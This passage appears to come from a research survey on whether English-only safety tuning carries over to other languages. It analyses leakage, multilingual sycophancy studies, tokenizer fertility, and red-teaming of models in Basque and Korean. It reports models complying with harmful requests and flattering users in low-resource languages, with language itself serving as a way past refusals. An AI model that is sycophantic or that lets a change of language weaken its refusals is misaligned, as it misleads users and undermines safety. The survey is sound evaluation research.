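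The results also depend heavily on Irish and Maltese, which have far less text than the other 22 languages and together account for about 45% of the variation in the predictor. Anything else that sets these two apart will look like an effect of resource level.

Translation errors can also affect results at this scale. A native speaker checked the 19 harmful requests that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless. One request for ways to take advantage of marginalized groups had become a request for ways to use those groups' advantages. The test also used only one answer per request. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated answers to the same request varied more in low-resource languages, so single answers are less reliable in the languages that matter most to this question.

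The regression contained no measure of distance. Only four of the 24 languages are from outside the Indo-European family: Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Maltese.

The table compares the Common Crawl shares listed by Kanepajs and colleagues with the leakage for eight languages in RefusEU, where the tuning was English-only. The leakage values are calculated from the attack success rates that Krasnodębska and colleagues published.

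| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Leakage, 70B model | Leakage, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.56% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| French | 4.22% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Polish | 1.80% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Czech | 1.03% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Slovak | 0.40% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Slovenian | 0.16% | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Lithuanian | 0.16% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Latvian | 0.09% | 0.13 | 0.10 |

In the 70B model, the four languages with more than 1% of Common Crawl have almost no leakage, and the four with less have between 0.13 and 0.27. The rank correlation between less text and more leakage is 0.79 in the 70B model and 0.57 in the 8B model, though with eight languages the 8B figure is compatible with chance. Czech and Slovak are the most informative pair because their grammar is nearly the same, but Czech has about two and a half times as much text and, in the 70B model, a quarter of the leakage. These results come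 from one training run per model, and all four low-text languages are Slavic or Baltic. They are still the closest available test of $b$ on real leakage, and they favour resource level as the predictor.

Resource level alone can't explain alignment failures, because the same languages affect different developers' models in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues gave the models identical prompts and found that GPT models tended to be least safe in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok was least safe in English. A fixed property of Swahili could produce opposite effects only by interacting with how each company trained its models.

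### Sycophancy in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to put several features into one regression. It tested six instruct models of 7 to 24 billion parameters for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The tests covered 38 languages, with 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, for a total of about 1.1 million forced choices.

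In one example, a user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is basically theft. The researchers supplied two fixed answers, one agreeing and one declining to agree, so the model did not write its own. They counted the model as sycophantic if it gave the agreeing answer the higher log-probability per token.

Shah and colleagues classed 19 languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and 5 as "zero-shot" (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia), which they describe as virtually absent from standard instruction tuning. The table gives the rate of sycophantic choices.

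| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

All six models were most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Eleven of those 14 languages are South Asian, and Sarvam-M's developers trained it for Indian languages in particular.

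Guessing may explain some of the rise. A model that can't follow the text and has no bias towards either answer will pick the agreeing one half the time. If Qwen guessed on 80% of the zero-shot prompts and otherwise behaved as it does in high-resource languages, its rate would match the study's figure of about 45%. For Llama, guessing on 43% of the prompts would be enough. Unbiased guessing can't lift a rate above 50%, so it doesn't fully explain the results for Aya, Mistral and Sarvam-M, or why several models chose the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

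The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about the same on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points in Qwen, for example). Shah and colleagues take this to mean that safety training fails to give extra protection where it matters most. The same result would also be expected if the model couldn't identify the topic.

The study also lacks measurements from before preference tuning. As Shah and colleagues point out, preference tuning often makes models more sycophantic, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. If that effect carried over only partly to Khmer, a tuned model would be less sycophantic in Khmer than in English. A high rate of sycophancy in Khmer could mean that a correction learned in English did not carry over, or that the model was already as sycophantic in Khmer before tuning. Only a comparison with the untuned models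 could show which.

### Family and script

Shah and colleagues next asked whether typology predicts sycophancy beyond resource level. For each model, they fitted a regression with resource tier alone, then added language family and script. This raised $R^2$, the share of the variation between languages that the regression accounts for, in all six models, by 0.175 to 0.312. They call the increase massive and conclude that structural properties of languages mediate sycophancy.

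However, $R^2$ never falls when a regression gains variables, even meaningless ones. With 38 languages, a regression with 37 variables can fit every language exactly, whatever the variables are. Each variable made of pure noise takes up on average an equal part of the variation, so with $p$ variables and $n$ languages the expected value is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{p}{n-1}$$

Twenty noise variables on 38 languages would give 20/37, or 0.54.

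A regression represents a category such as script with a yes-or-no variable for every script except one. The 38 languages fall into 3 tiers, 10 families and 18 scripts, which makes 2 + 9 + 17 = 28 variables. Three of these are redundant because some families and scripts always occur together. For example, all the Dravidian languages in the study have scripts that no other family uses. The remaining 25 variables would give an $R^2$ of 0.68 on pure noise.

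What matters is the gain over the tier-only regression. The 23 variables for family and script should take up 23/35 of whatever variation the tiers left over, if they are noise. Adjusted $R^2$ makes a similar allowance in a single number:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1 - R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1}$$

Its expected value is zero on pure noise, and it rises only when new variables do better than chance. The table compares the published gains with these benchmarks, which assume that each category had its own variable.

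| Model | $R^2$, tier only | $R^2$, with family and script | Gain | Gain expected from noise | Adjusted $R^2$, tier only | Adjusted $R^2$, with family and script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.286 | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.175 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.312 | 0.44 | 0.29 | −0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.204 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
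| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.266 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.189 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

By this measure, language family and script predicted alignment failures no better than random labels did. The gain from using them was smaller than chance would produce in five models and about equal to chance in Sarvam-M.

The comparison depends on that assumption, though. Several gains are so far below the noise benchmark that the researchers may have merged rare families or scripts into broader groups, but they don't say whether they did. If family and script contributed only 10 variables in total, noise would account for 29% of the leftover variation. All six actual gains would exceed that benchmark, since they accounted for 42% to 67%. Without the list of variables, the published figures aren't enough to determine whether the gains exceed noise.

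Shah and colleagues also identify the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts as strong predictors of sycophancy. Thirteen of the 18 scripts, including these three, belong to only one language each. The variable for Khmer script is therefore a variable for Khmer itself, and adjusting it can make the regression fit Khmer perfectly. The regression can't separate the effect of the script from the effects of the language's small amount of text, its translations or anything else about the language.

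Even the comparison with other zero-shot languages is weak. Odia is also the only language in the sample that uses its script, so with a variable for every script, only Assamese, which shares its script and family with Bengali, can be used to separate the effect of being zero-shot from that of script. The estimated effect of Khmer script therefore depends partly on how Assamese differs from Bengali.

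Translation is another possible cause. The researchers used NLLB for 13 languages, all South Asian, and other translation systems for the rest. If NLLB made the agreeing answers slightly more or less natural, that would appear in the regression as an effect of Dravidian or Indic scripts. Two annotators per language checked the translations and gave matching ratings about 90% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they judged a translation to be accurate.

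### Why 38 languages are fewer than 38 observations

Regressions of this kind treat each language as a separate piece of evidence. Of the 38 languages, 20 are Indo-European. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian share most of their grammar, their alphabet, many of their words and a good deal of their web content, so a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. If the results for $n$ languages correlate with one another at $r$, their average is worth only this many independent languages:

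$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For 20 languages and an invented $r$ of 0.5, the formula gives 1.9. The true correlation is unknown, and it should fall once the regression includes features that related languages share. But the formula still shows why researchers learn little about whether Indo-European languages differ from others by adding a fifth Romance language to a study.

A better check is to leave out a whole language family, fit the regression to the rest and predict the missing languages. Leaving out one language at a time is too easy a test, because the regression can use Spanish to predict Portuguese. A regression with a separate variable for each family can't be tested on a missing family, because it has no estimate for that family. Turkish, Korean and Japanese are each the only member of their family in the sycophancy study, so no other language in the data can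 confirm the effects the regression attributes to those families. For an isolate such as Basque, the family variable identifies only that language, so it can't help predict any other. The effects of features that recur across families, such as case marking or the amount of text, can be estimated from the remaining families.

### Tokenizer fertility

In their sycophancy study, Shah and colleagues treat fertility as the main factor. They propose that models process meaning less reliably when text is heavily fragmented, so the refusals they learned in English fail to trigger. They plot fertility against sycophancy for each model and report a strong positive correlation in general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. In Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, the two are largely uncorrelated.

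Their fertility measure counts tokens per space-separated word, which greatly inflates the values for Khmer, Lao and Burmese because these languages don't put spaces between words. They are three of the five zero-shot languages, and the inflation pushes them towards the corner of the plot where fertility and sycophancy are both high. Thai, Chinese and Japanese have the same problem but are high-resource, so their inflated values weaken the correlation. Counting tokens per sentence on sentences with the same meaning would avoid the problem in both groups.

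The sycophancy score is an average per token, so it may depend directly on fertility. A tokenizer rarely splits two answers in one language to exactly the same degree. If it did, both averages would shrink by the same factor and the choice between the answers would not change. The numbers below are invented, and the total log-probabilities are the same in both languages.

| | Agreeing answer | Disagreeing answer | Choice |
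|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −40 | −36 | disagree |
| English: 20 tokens each, average per token | −2.00 | −1.80 | disagree |
| Khmer: 100 and 80 tokens, average per token | −0.40 | −0.45 | agree |

The model assigns a higher probability to the disagreeing answer in both languages, but it is counted as sycophantic in Khmer because the tokenizer split the agreeing answer into more pieces. The error could just as easily go in the other direction, so it would create a trend only if the tokenizer regularly split the words in one kind of answer more finely than those in the other.

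Copying from the prompt could produce a more systematic bias. In the published examples, the agreeing answers repeat more of the user's words than the disagreeing ones do. Even in a language it barely knows, a model can repeat words from the prompt much more easily than it can produce new ones. The worse the model's Khmer, the more this should favour the agreeing answer. Measured sycophancy would then rise in high-fertility languages even if the model were no more willing to agree. Researchers could check for this by scoring the same answers without the prompt, or after an unrelated prompt, and subtracting that score from the original. They could also repeat the analysis with total log-probabilities or averages per character.

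Shah and colleagues argue that the two specialised models, Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, provide "causal evidence" for the role of the tokenizer. Both have tokenizers that handle Indic scripts efficiently, and both show low sycophancy in the low-resource languages that benefit. Sycophancy rises again in Khmer and Lao, where fertility is much higher.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenizer because, according to the study, the two models also had special training for the languages in question. Elsewhere, Shah and colleagues use the same two models as evidence that the coverage of the training data is what matters. A causal test would train two copies of a model on the same text with different tokenizers, then tune both on the same English preference pairs.

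The mathematics study by Enevoldsen and colleagues found no significant effect of fertility within languages, which also casts doubt on this account. Mathematics may depend on tokens differently from agreement or refusal, but no equally careful result links fertility to alignment failures.

### Word order and overall distance

Word order can't be the main cause of the alignment failures that Bu and colleagues found after English-only DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, because the results for each kind of word order cover nearly the full range. Their test set includes many verb-final languages, and among these the share of safe answers after tuning was 97.8% in Japanese but 17.2% in Kurdish. Chinese and Swahili, which put the verb before the object as English does, ended at 98.3% and 7.2%.

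A smaller effect could still exist. In translation, Hirak and colleagues found a penalty for head-final languages after controlling for text. The 60-language study by Neuwinger and colleagues contains weak evidence of something similar. Of the 11 languages in the earlier table, Korean, Basque and Turkish had the highest ASR in the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and all three are verb-final. But in Apertus, Turkish had the second-lowest ASR of the 11. Since the pattern does not hold in both models, it is more likely to reflect what each developer trained on than verb position.

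The most careful study of overall distance is still the mathematics study by Enevoldsen and colleagues, which looked for the point in a solution where models began to fail. Distance had a small, statistically insignificant effect on whether models read the right numbers out of the problem (−0.08 in log-odds per standard deviation). The effect grew to −0.15 for the intermediate calculations and −0.25 for the final answer. The effect of resource level also grew, from 0.32 to 0.77, but it was significant from the start. A stock refusal is far shorter than a worked solution, so if errors due to distance mostly build up over many steps, distance may affect refusal less than it affects mathematics.

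The same study measured a simple trained behaviour, whether models put the final answer in a box as instructed. Compliance ranged from 94.5% in German to 77.1% in Marathi. Both languages are Indo-European, but Marathi has much less text, uses a different script and puts the verb last, so this pair can't separate the effects of these differences.

The problem with related languages is more severe in studies that compare pairs of languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested whether pushing a model along an internal direction taken from one language works less well in more distant languages. Its 17 languages form 272 ordered pairs, and each language appears in 32 of them, so one unusual language can distort the overall trend. After subtracting the effect of random pushes, the correlation between distance and success was −0.22. The p-value would be below 0.001 if the 272 pairs were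 independent, but it was 0.155 when the analysis treated the 17 languages as the units. Among the 13 languages in which the internal measurement worked, the correlation was only −0.09.

Distance did predict how well the direction described other languages, with a correlation of −0.66. It therefore seems to affect how similarly a model represents two languages, but it has not been shown to affect how an intervention in one changes the other. English-only tuning is an intervention, so the null result for steering is more relevant here than the correlation, although retraining may have different effects from steering.

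### The regression that nobody has run

The mathematics study's design would suit the missing test. Enevoldsen and colleagues chose 15 languages so that no two features, such as script and resource level, always occurred together. Their regression also gave each language its own random effect, a term that absorbs whatever is peculiar to that language. The coefficient for distance is then judged against the variation between languages, so thousands of extra answers in one language, such as Marathi, can't make it look more certain than it is.

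For leakage, the same regression would compare answers from before and after English-only tuning and test whether the change in log-odds shrinks with distance. This would need more languages. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4 between distance and leakage requires about 48 independent languages, and more if many are related. The 60-language test set of Neuwinger and colleagues comes close. Scoring a model on it before and after English-only tuning would supply the data. Preferably, the model's developers would have published how much text they used in each language.

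Even a good regression may be less useful in practice than a small direct test. When Enevoldsen and colleagues held out a language and predicted how a given model would score in it, the typical error was 6.0 percentage points. Testing the model on ten problems in that language reduced the error to 4.2 points. The best-supported predictor of toxicity is also a direct measurement, the accuracy of sentence retrieval.

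| Predictor | Support so far | Main confound | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource level | Strongest. It tracks leakage in the 70B RefusEU model, harmful answers from two of the five models that Kanepajs and colleagues tested, and sycophancy in all six that Shah and colleagues tested | Developers also do more safety tuning in large languages | Vary the amount of text in one language during pretraining, then tune on English alone |
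| Family | Weak. The gain in $R^2$ may be no better than chance | Region, amount of text and translation system | Predict leakage in families left out of the regression |
| Script | Weak, from the same regressions | Most scripts in the study belong to a single language | Test one language in two scripts, such as Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic |
| Fertility | Correlates with sycophancy in some models, but has no clear effect within a language in mathematics | Amount of text, missing spaces and a score averaged per token | Train on the same text with two tokenizers, then tune on English alone |
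| Word order | Very weak. Verb-final languages range from among the safest to among the least safe | Amount of text and differences between developers | Compare verb-final and verb-medial languages with equal text, in several families |
| Overall distance | A small effect in mathematics, and none established for leakage | Correlates at 0.8 with fertility | Compare results before and after English-only tuning in about 50 languages, with text in the regression |

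## Language isolates: Basque and Korean

A regression can't show how being an isolate affects transfer to Basque, because no other language belongs to its family. We can only examine the reasoning and compare particular languages. The argument is that related languages share words and grammar, so a model learns something about each from text in the others. An isolate has no relatives, so the model would represent it less like English, and behaviour trained on English pairs would carry over less well.

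### What relatives contribute

Galician, a language of north-western Spain, is closely related to Spanish. "Write a message in the bank's name" is *Escribe unha mensaxe en nome do banco* in Galician and *Escribe un mensaje en nombre del banco* in Spanish. A model that knows Spanish could probably understand the Galician sentence even with little Galician text in its training. The Basque version is *Idatzi mezu bat bankuaren izenean*, in which only *banku* resembles the Spanish.

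The help comes from Spanish rather than English. Finnish and Turkish are no more closely related to English than Basque is, but Basque has no relative with plenty of text. Isolation should therefore matter most for a language with little text of its own, and much less for Korean.

The grammatical part of the argument is weak, because unrelated languages can have similar structures, as Basque and Turkish do.

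Basque vocabulary isn't fully isolated either. Basque uses the Latin alphabet and has borrowed from Latin and its descendants for about two thousand years. Words that mark a request as sensitive are often shared across languages. One tester asked a model in Basque whether a Muslim or a Buddhist was more likely to be a terrorist, using the words *musulmana*, *budista* and *terrorista*. Such words may help a model recognise the topic, but this one still answered "the Muslim". Korean has also borrowed the word "terrorist" but writes it in Hangul, so its tokens don't match the Basque ones. Shah and colleagues associated Latin script with less sycophancy, but their regression couldn't separate script from other traits.

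A model isn't necessarily safe in a language that has relatives. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with 92.0% of harmful requests in Tajik, a variety of Persian, and 87.9% in Bashkir, which is related to Turkish. Neuwinger and colleagues' Basque results showed that refusal training can work in a language without relatives.

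It is harder to check whether models represent Basque less like English, because the toxicity experiment that linked such representations to transfer didn't include Basque. If the problem is a lack of text rather than a lack of related languages, training on more Basque text should reduce it.

### Preference pairs in Basque

Corral and colleagues applied DPO to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had already trained on Basque text and translated instructions, and to Meta's instruct version, which had no added Basque training. They used the same preference pairs for both, machine-translated into Basque from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4. A native speaker then marked each model's answers to 100 Basque instructions.

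| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque-adapted, before DPO | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| Basque-adapted, after DPO | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Meta's instruct version, before DPO | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Meta's instruct version, after DPO | 2 | 25 | 73 |

Corral and colleagues conclude that DPO works much better in a model that already has some command of Basque. That is plausible, but 100 instructions is a small sample. The drop from 6 to 2 correct answers could be due to chance even if no answer improved, and the rise from 23 to 30 is statistically significant only if DPO turned at most one correct answer into a wrong one. However, an earlier comparison gives their conclusion some support. The same translated instructions produced 23 correct answers in the Basque-adapted base model and 14 in the ordinary one.

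The preference pairs were in Basque, so the poor result with Meta's model can't be a failure of transfer from English. It suggests that a model's weak Basque limits preference tuning, whatever language the pairs are in. The most useful additional experiment would tune the Basque-adapted model on the original English pairs. English pairs from the same collection improved Yang and colleagues' Llama model in German and Russian.

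### Basque text and English instructions

Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, varied the starting model and training data more systematically, though they didn't use preference tuning. They started from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a base model with extra training on Basque text, and Meta's instruct model. They then trained these on Basque text (about 3.5 billion tokens), English instructions, Basque instructions, or combinations. This gave 18 distinct variants, including Meta's original.

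Meta's instruct model wrote the English instructions and answers, so that no stronger model would influence the results. The Basque-trained base model translated them. About 1,680 Basque speakers then made 12,890 pairwise comparisons of answers from different models. Sainz and colleagues converted these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula and averaged each model's accuracy on 14 Basque benchmarks.

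| Starting model | Added training | Human score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | none | 722 | 51.8% |
| Instruct | Basque instructions | 918 | 56.8% |
| Instruct | Basque text | 942 | 62.7% |
| Instruct | Basque text, English instructions | 1038 | 64.2% |
| Instruct | Basque text, Basque instructions | 1050 | 63.7% |
| Base | Basque instructions | 896 | 52.9% |
| Base | Basque text, English instructions | 1017 | 60.9% |
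| Base | Basque text, Basque instructions | 985 | 59.0% |

Basque text made the largest difference when a model had no other Basque training. Sainz and colleagues report that it added up to 12 points of accuracy and over 300 points in the human comparisons, but these figures match the gap between the original instruct model and the one trained on Basque text and English instructions. Basque text alone accounts for 220 of the 316 points in the human comparisons. Sainz and colleagues think the instructions helped the model retain skills it would otherwise have lost while learning Basque.

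A 316-point lead means winning about 69% of comparisons by the formula printed in the paper, but 86% on the standard Elo scale. The paper says its scores are consistent with the standard scale.

The most important result for transfer is that English instructions worked about as well as Basque ones once the model had been trained on Basque text. Starting from the instruct model, the scores were 1038 and 1050, within the margin of error. Starting from the base model, English instructions did better. The Basque instructions were machine-translated, so better ones might have outperformed the English ones. Still, this is good evidence that a behaviour trained in English can carry over to an isolate if the model has been trained on enough text in that language.

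### Safety and bias after adding Basque

Sainz and colleagues also ran a small safety test with 50 prompts, some harmful and some harmless but similar in wording, in matching Basque and English versions. Three people labelled the answers. The table also shows accuracy on the bias test BBQ and its Basque version, BasqBBQ, which check whether a model chooses a stereotyped answer over the correct one. "Adapted" models were trained on Basque text and English instructions.

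| Model | Unsafe answers, Basque | Unsafe answers, English | Bias test, Basque | Bias test, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base, adapted | 44% | 20% | 51.7% | 72.4% |
| 8B instruct, adapted | 24% | 16% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| 8B instruct, original | 8% | 4% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| 70B instruct, adapted | 4% | 4% | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| 70B instruct, original | 20% | 8% | 84.9% | 95.3% |

The two adapted 8B models received the same added training, so they differ mainly in whether Meta had already given them instruction and preference tuning. Meta does not officially support Basque in Llama 3.1. The model with Meta's tuning gave fewer unsafe answers in Basque, and Sainz and colleagues conclude that much of its alignment carried over.

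The bias results support this conclusion better than the safety results do. Meta's tuning raised accuracy by 19.1 points in Basque and 14.7 in English. In log-odds, the gains were 0.82 and 0.94, so leakage was only slight. The unsafe rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that only 25 harmful prompts were used. In that case, unsafe answers would have fallen from 11 to 6 in Basque (44% to 24%) and from 5 to 4 in English.

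According to Sainz and colleagues, the original 8B model had a low unsafe rate in Basque because it understood the requests poorly and gave inconsistent but harmless answers. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* reports the same pattern in Hausa. None of the models refused any of the harmless Basque prompts.

Poor comprehension affects the bias test too, but in the opposite direction, because a model that misreads a Basque question can pick the wrong answer without being biased. Multiple-choice questions can also miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. *Are Social Biases in LLMs Consistent across Generative Tasks?* (2026) addressed this by introducing BasqBBG, which tests freely written Basque text for eight categories of bias.

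### Truthfulness in Basque and its neighbours

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu et al., 2025) allows a comparison between Basque and languages that have close relatives. Professional translators put the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The researchers tested the base and instruct versions of six models and used a trained judge model to score their written answers.

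On average, the instruct versions gave truthful answers to 76.5% of the questions in English, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque. Galician also has little text available, though more than Basque, so its higher score could reflect transfer from Spanish and Portuguese.

The effect of tuning is harder to interpret, because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful. The base models gave uninformative answers to 15–19% of questions in the three Romance languages, but to only 6–7% in English and Basque. This inflated the Romance base scores and made the gains from tuning look smaller. The table shows the average gain in percentage points from base to instruct version, calculated from the published scores. The corrected figures remove the base models' uninformative answers, assuming that the judge counted all of them as truthful.

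| Language | Gemma 2 (two models) | Gemma 2, corrected | Llama 3 and 3.1 (four models) | Llama, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 33 | 40 | 29 | 34 |
| Spanish | 34 | 50 | 14 | 34 |
| Catalan | 30 | 39 | 14 | 32 |
| Galician | 27 | 40 | 6 | 27 |
| Basque | 30 | 35 | 5 | 12 |

In the Llama models, the gain in Galician after correction was close to that in English, while the gain in Basque was only about a third as large, which fits the argument from isolation. But in Google's Gemma 2 models, the gain in Basque was almost as large as in English, so isolation can't by itself prevent such gains. A likelier explanation for the difference between the models is that Gemma 2 learned more Basque, either before or during tuning.

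The judge was itself a Gemma 2 model, but a judge from the Llama family gave nearly the same scores. A bigger limitation is that the companies may not have tuned their models only in English. For example, Meta officially supports Spanish and Portuguese in Llama 3.1, and tuning in those languages may have helped the model in Galician.

### Red-teaming in Basque

Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models*, had ten people look for biased and unsafe answers in two three-hour sessions. They held 590 conversations in Spanish and 80 in Basque, 670 in total. All the Basque conversations were with Salamandra 7B, a small model from a Spanish public project, trained on data that emphasised Spain's languages, including Basque. The Basque results can therefore be separated out for Salamandra, but there are none for the other two models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek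 R1.

Salamandra gave inappropriate answers in 67.5% of the Basque conversations and 43.1% of the Spanish ones. The rates for Basque and Spanish were 83.3% and 54.2% in the safety conversations, and 54.5% and 39.1% in the bias conversations.

This is a large gap, but the conversations weren't translations of each other. Three testers worked in Basque, and they may have chosen different topics or pushed the model harder than the testers working in Spanish did. The study also didn't test Salamandra's base version, so it can't show whether tuning had less effect in Basque or the model was already worse in Basque before tuning.

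### Korean, with far more text

Korean is an isolate or close to one, so if isolation alone weakened transfer, Korean should have problems similar to Basque's even though far more Korean text is available. English-only tuning did reduce toxicity relatively little in Korean, which is the main sign of such a problem. However, the model tested, mGPT, had seen little Korean text, which could also explain the result.

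*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compares English and Korean in detail in newer models. The test, from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, has 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless one. Native speakers translated them into Korean. For the 670 tasks that name specific places or institutions, they also wrote versions with Korean settings in both languages. In one, the Anheung Test Site in South Korea replaces Groom Lake in the United States.

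Each harmful task has up to seven yes-or-no criteria, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A refusal scores 0. If a task had three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that met only the second would score 2/6, or 33 out of 100.

Answers were consistently less harmful in Korean than in English across models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and several Korean models. The effect of the setting varied, and in some models a Korean setting partly cancelled the reduction in harm from using the Korean language.

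The prompts used tactics such as role play and emotional appeals, which may work less well after translation, so Lee and colleagues also tested direct requests without these tactics. Closed models' answers were still slightly less harmful in Korean than in English, but open models produced more harmful answers in Korean. The lower harm scores in Korean on the original prompts are thus partly due to how the prompts were written. The scoring may also exaggerate safety in Korean, because a vague or incomplete answer meets fewer criteria even if the model complied.

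Other Korean tests seem to conflict with these results because they measure something different. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) tests models that accept images as well as text. According to Lee and colleagues, attacks based on Korean culture succeeded more often than generic ones, which is a difference between topics, not between Korean and English. HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, had the lowest attack success rate on the culture-specific prompts but also the highest refusal rate.

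None of these evaluations separates the effect of English-only tuning from other factors. They show that a language isolate with plenty of text need not be a weak point for current models, although open models may still have a gap on direct requests.

### What a difference between Basque and Korean would show

If tuning on the same English preference pairs made a model refuse reliably in Korean but not in Basque, neither isolation nor the grammar the two languages share would be enough to explain the failure in Basque. The leading explanation would be Basque's lack of text. Isolation could still contribute, because having related languages may matter only when a language has little text of its own.

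Testing that possibility requires comparing Basque with a language that has similar grammar, equally little text and a well-documented relative. Azerbaijani would be a reasonable choice if researchers matched the amount of text. It is agglutinative and verb-final, is closely related to Turkish, and uses the Latin alphabet in Azerbaijan. If English-only tuning worked clearly better in Azerbaijani than in Basque, that would support the argument from isolation. Galician is less suitable because its grammar is also much closer to English.

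If a model failed equally in Basque and Korean, testing it in Turkish would help show whether isolation was the reason, because Turkish shares much of their grammar but has related languages. In the test by Neuwinger and colleagues, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about equally unsafe in all three languages. The result doesn't suggest that isolation made the model less safe, but it reveals little about what English tuning contributed.

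The tuning experiments on toxicity and refusal include no results for other isolates, such as Burushaski in northern Pakistan or Ainu in Japan. Both have so little text that a test might mostly measure the model's failure to understand the language. Georgian is a more practical substitute. It belongs to a small family, but its relatives, such as Mingrelian, have so little text that a model gets almost no help from them. Neuwinger and colleagues found that multilingual refusal training worked in Georgian too, but they didn't test training on English pairs alone.

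## Morphologically rich languages

Basque has rich morphology and no known relatives, and some researchers think English-only tuning works poorly in Basque because of the morphology rather than the lack of relatives. They argue that rich morphology makes a tokenizer break words into more pieces, that models represent fragmented words less well, and that weaker representations trigger trained refusals less reliably. If all three claims were true, English-only tuning should also work poorly in Turkish and Finnish, even though both have ample training text.

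### More endings, more tokens

Languages with many endings have more word forms than a tokenizer can store whole. Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky (2026) describe in *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* how Turkic languages such as Kazakh use chains of suffixes to mark tense, case and possession, so one word may correspond to an English phrase or clause.

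However, the effect of morphology alone seems to be small. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) tokenized translations of the same sentences in 63 languages, using a separate tokenizer for each language that was trained only on that language. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens than fusional ones.

Fragmentation is much worse when a tokenizer's vocabulary was built mostly for other languages. *SozKZ*, a project that trained small Kazakh models from scratch, compared tokenizers on ten Kazakh sentences. Llama 2's tokenizer used 4.90 tokens per word and the project's own used 1.44, although both have 32,000 entries. Ten sentences is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Most of the fragmentation therefore comes from the text used to build the tokenizer, and a developer could avoid it.

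### Whether fragmentation does harm

Arnett and Bergen also analysed 1,989 small models covering 252 languages, each trained on a single language. Even when trained on the same number of tokens, the models predicted text less well in agglutinative languages than in fusional ones. They tested three explanations for this gap.

One explanation was that tokenizers split agglutinative words in the wrong places. For example, the Basque word *aldiz* consists of *aldi* and *z*, so a tokenizer that splits it into *al* and *diz* misses the boundary. But in a test of 22 languages, tokenizers found the boundary more often in agglutinative languages (66.3%) than in fusional ones (53.3%), and finding it was not correlated with better prediction. Another explanation was that the agglutinative texts took more tokens, but token counts didn't predict performance either.

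The best-supported explanation was the amount of training text. Computers store a Latin letter in one byte and a Cyrillic letter in two, so a megabyte of Kazakh contains far less text than a megabyte of English. Longer words can add to the difference. In a second set of models, whose developers had adjusted the amount of training data to account for this, perplexity was 8% higher in agglutinative languages, a difference that was no longer statistically significant.

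That doesn't prove there is no gap. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out that perplexity also depends on how a tokenizer splits the text. Their survey reaches a similar conclusion about morphology, which they think does harm mainly when combined with poor tokenization and too little data. But they also cite studies in which splitting words between morphemes improved performance, so where words are split may matter more than Arnett and Bergen found.

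Comparing tokenizers within one language keeps morphology constant. *LAMB* (2026) did this for Latin, a richly inflected language, using models with 12 different tokenizers. Lower fertility correlated strongly with better part-of-speech labelling (−0.94) and name recognition (−0.80). It had no significant correlation with performance at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, which is probably closer to recognising a harmful request. The models also differed in their training text, and the study's own model did best despite having the highest fertility of the Latin-specific models.

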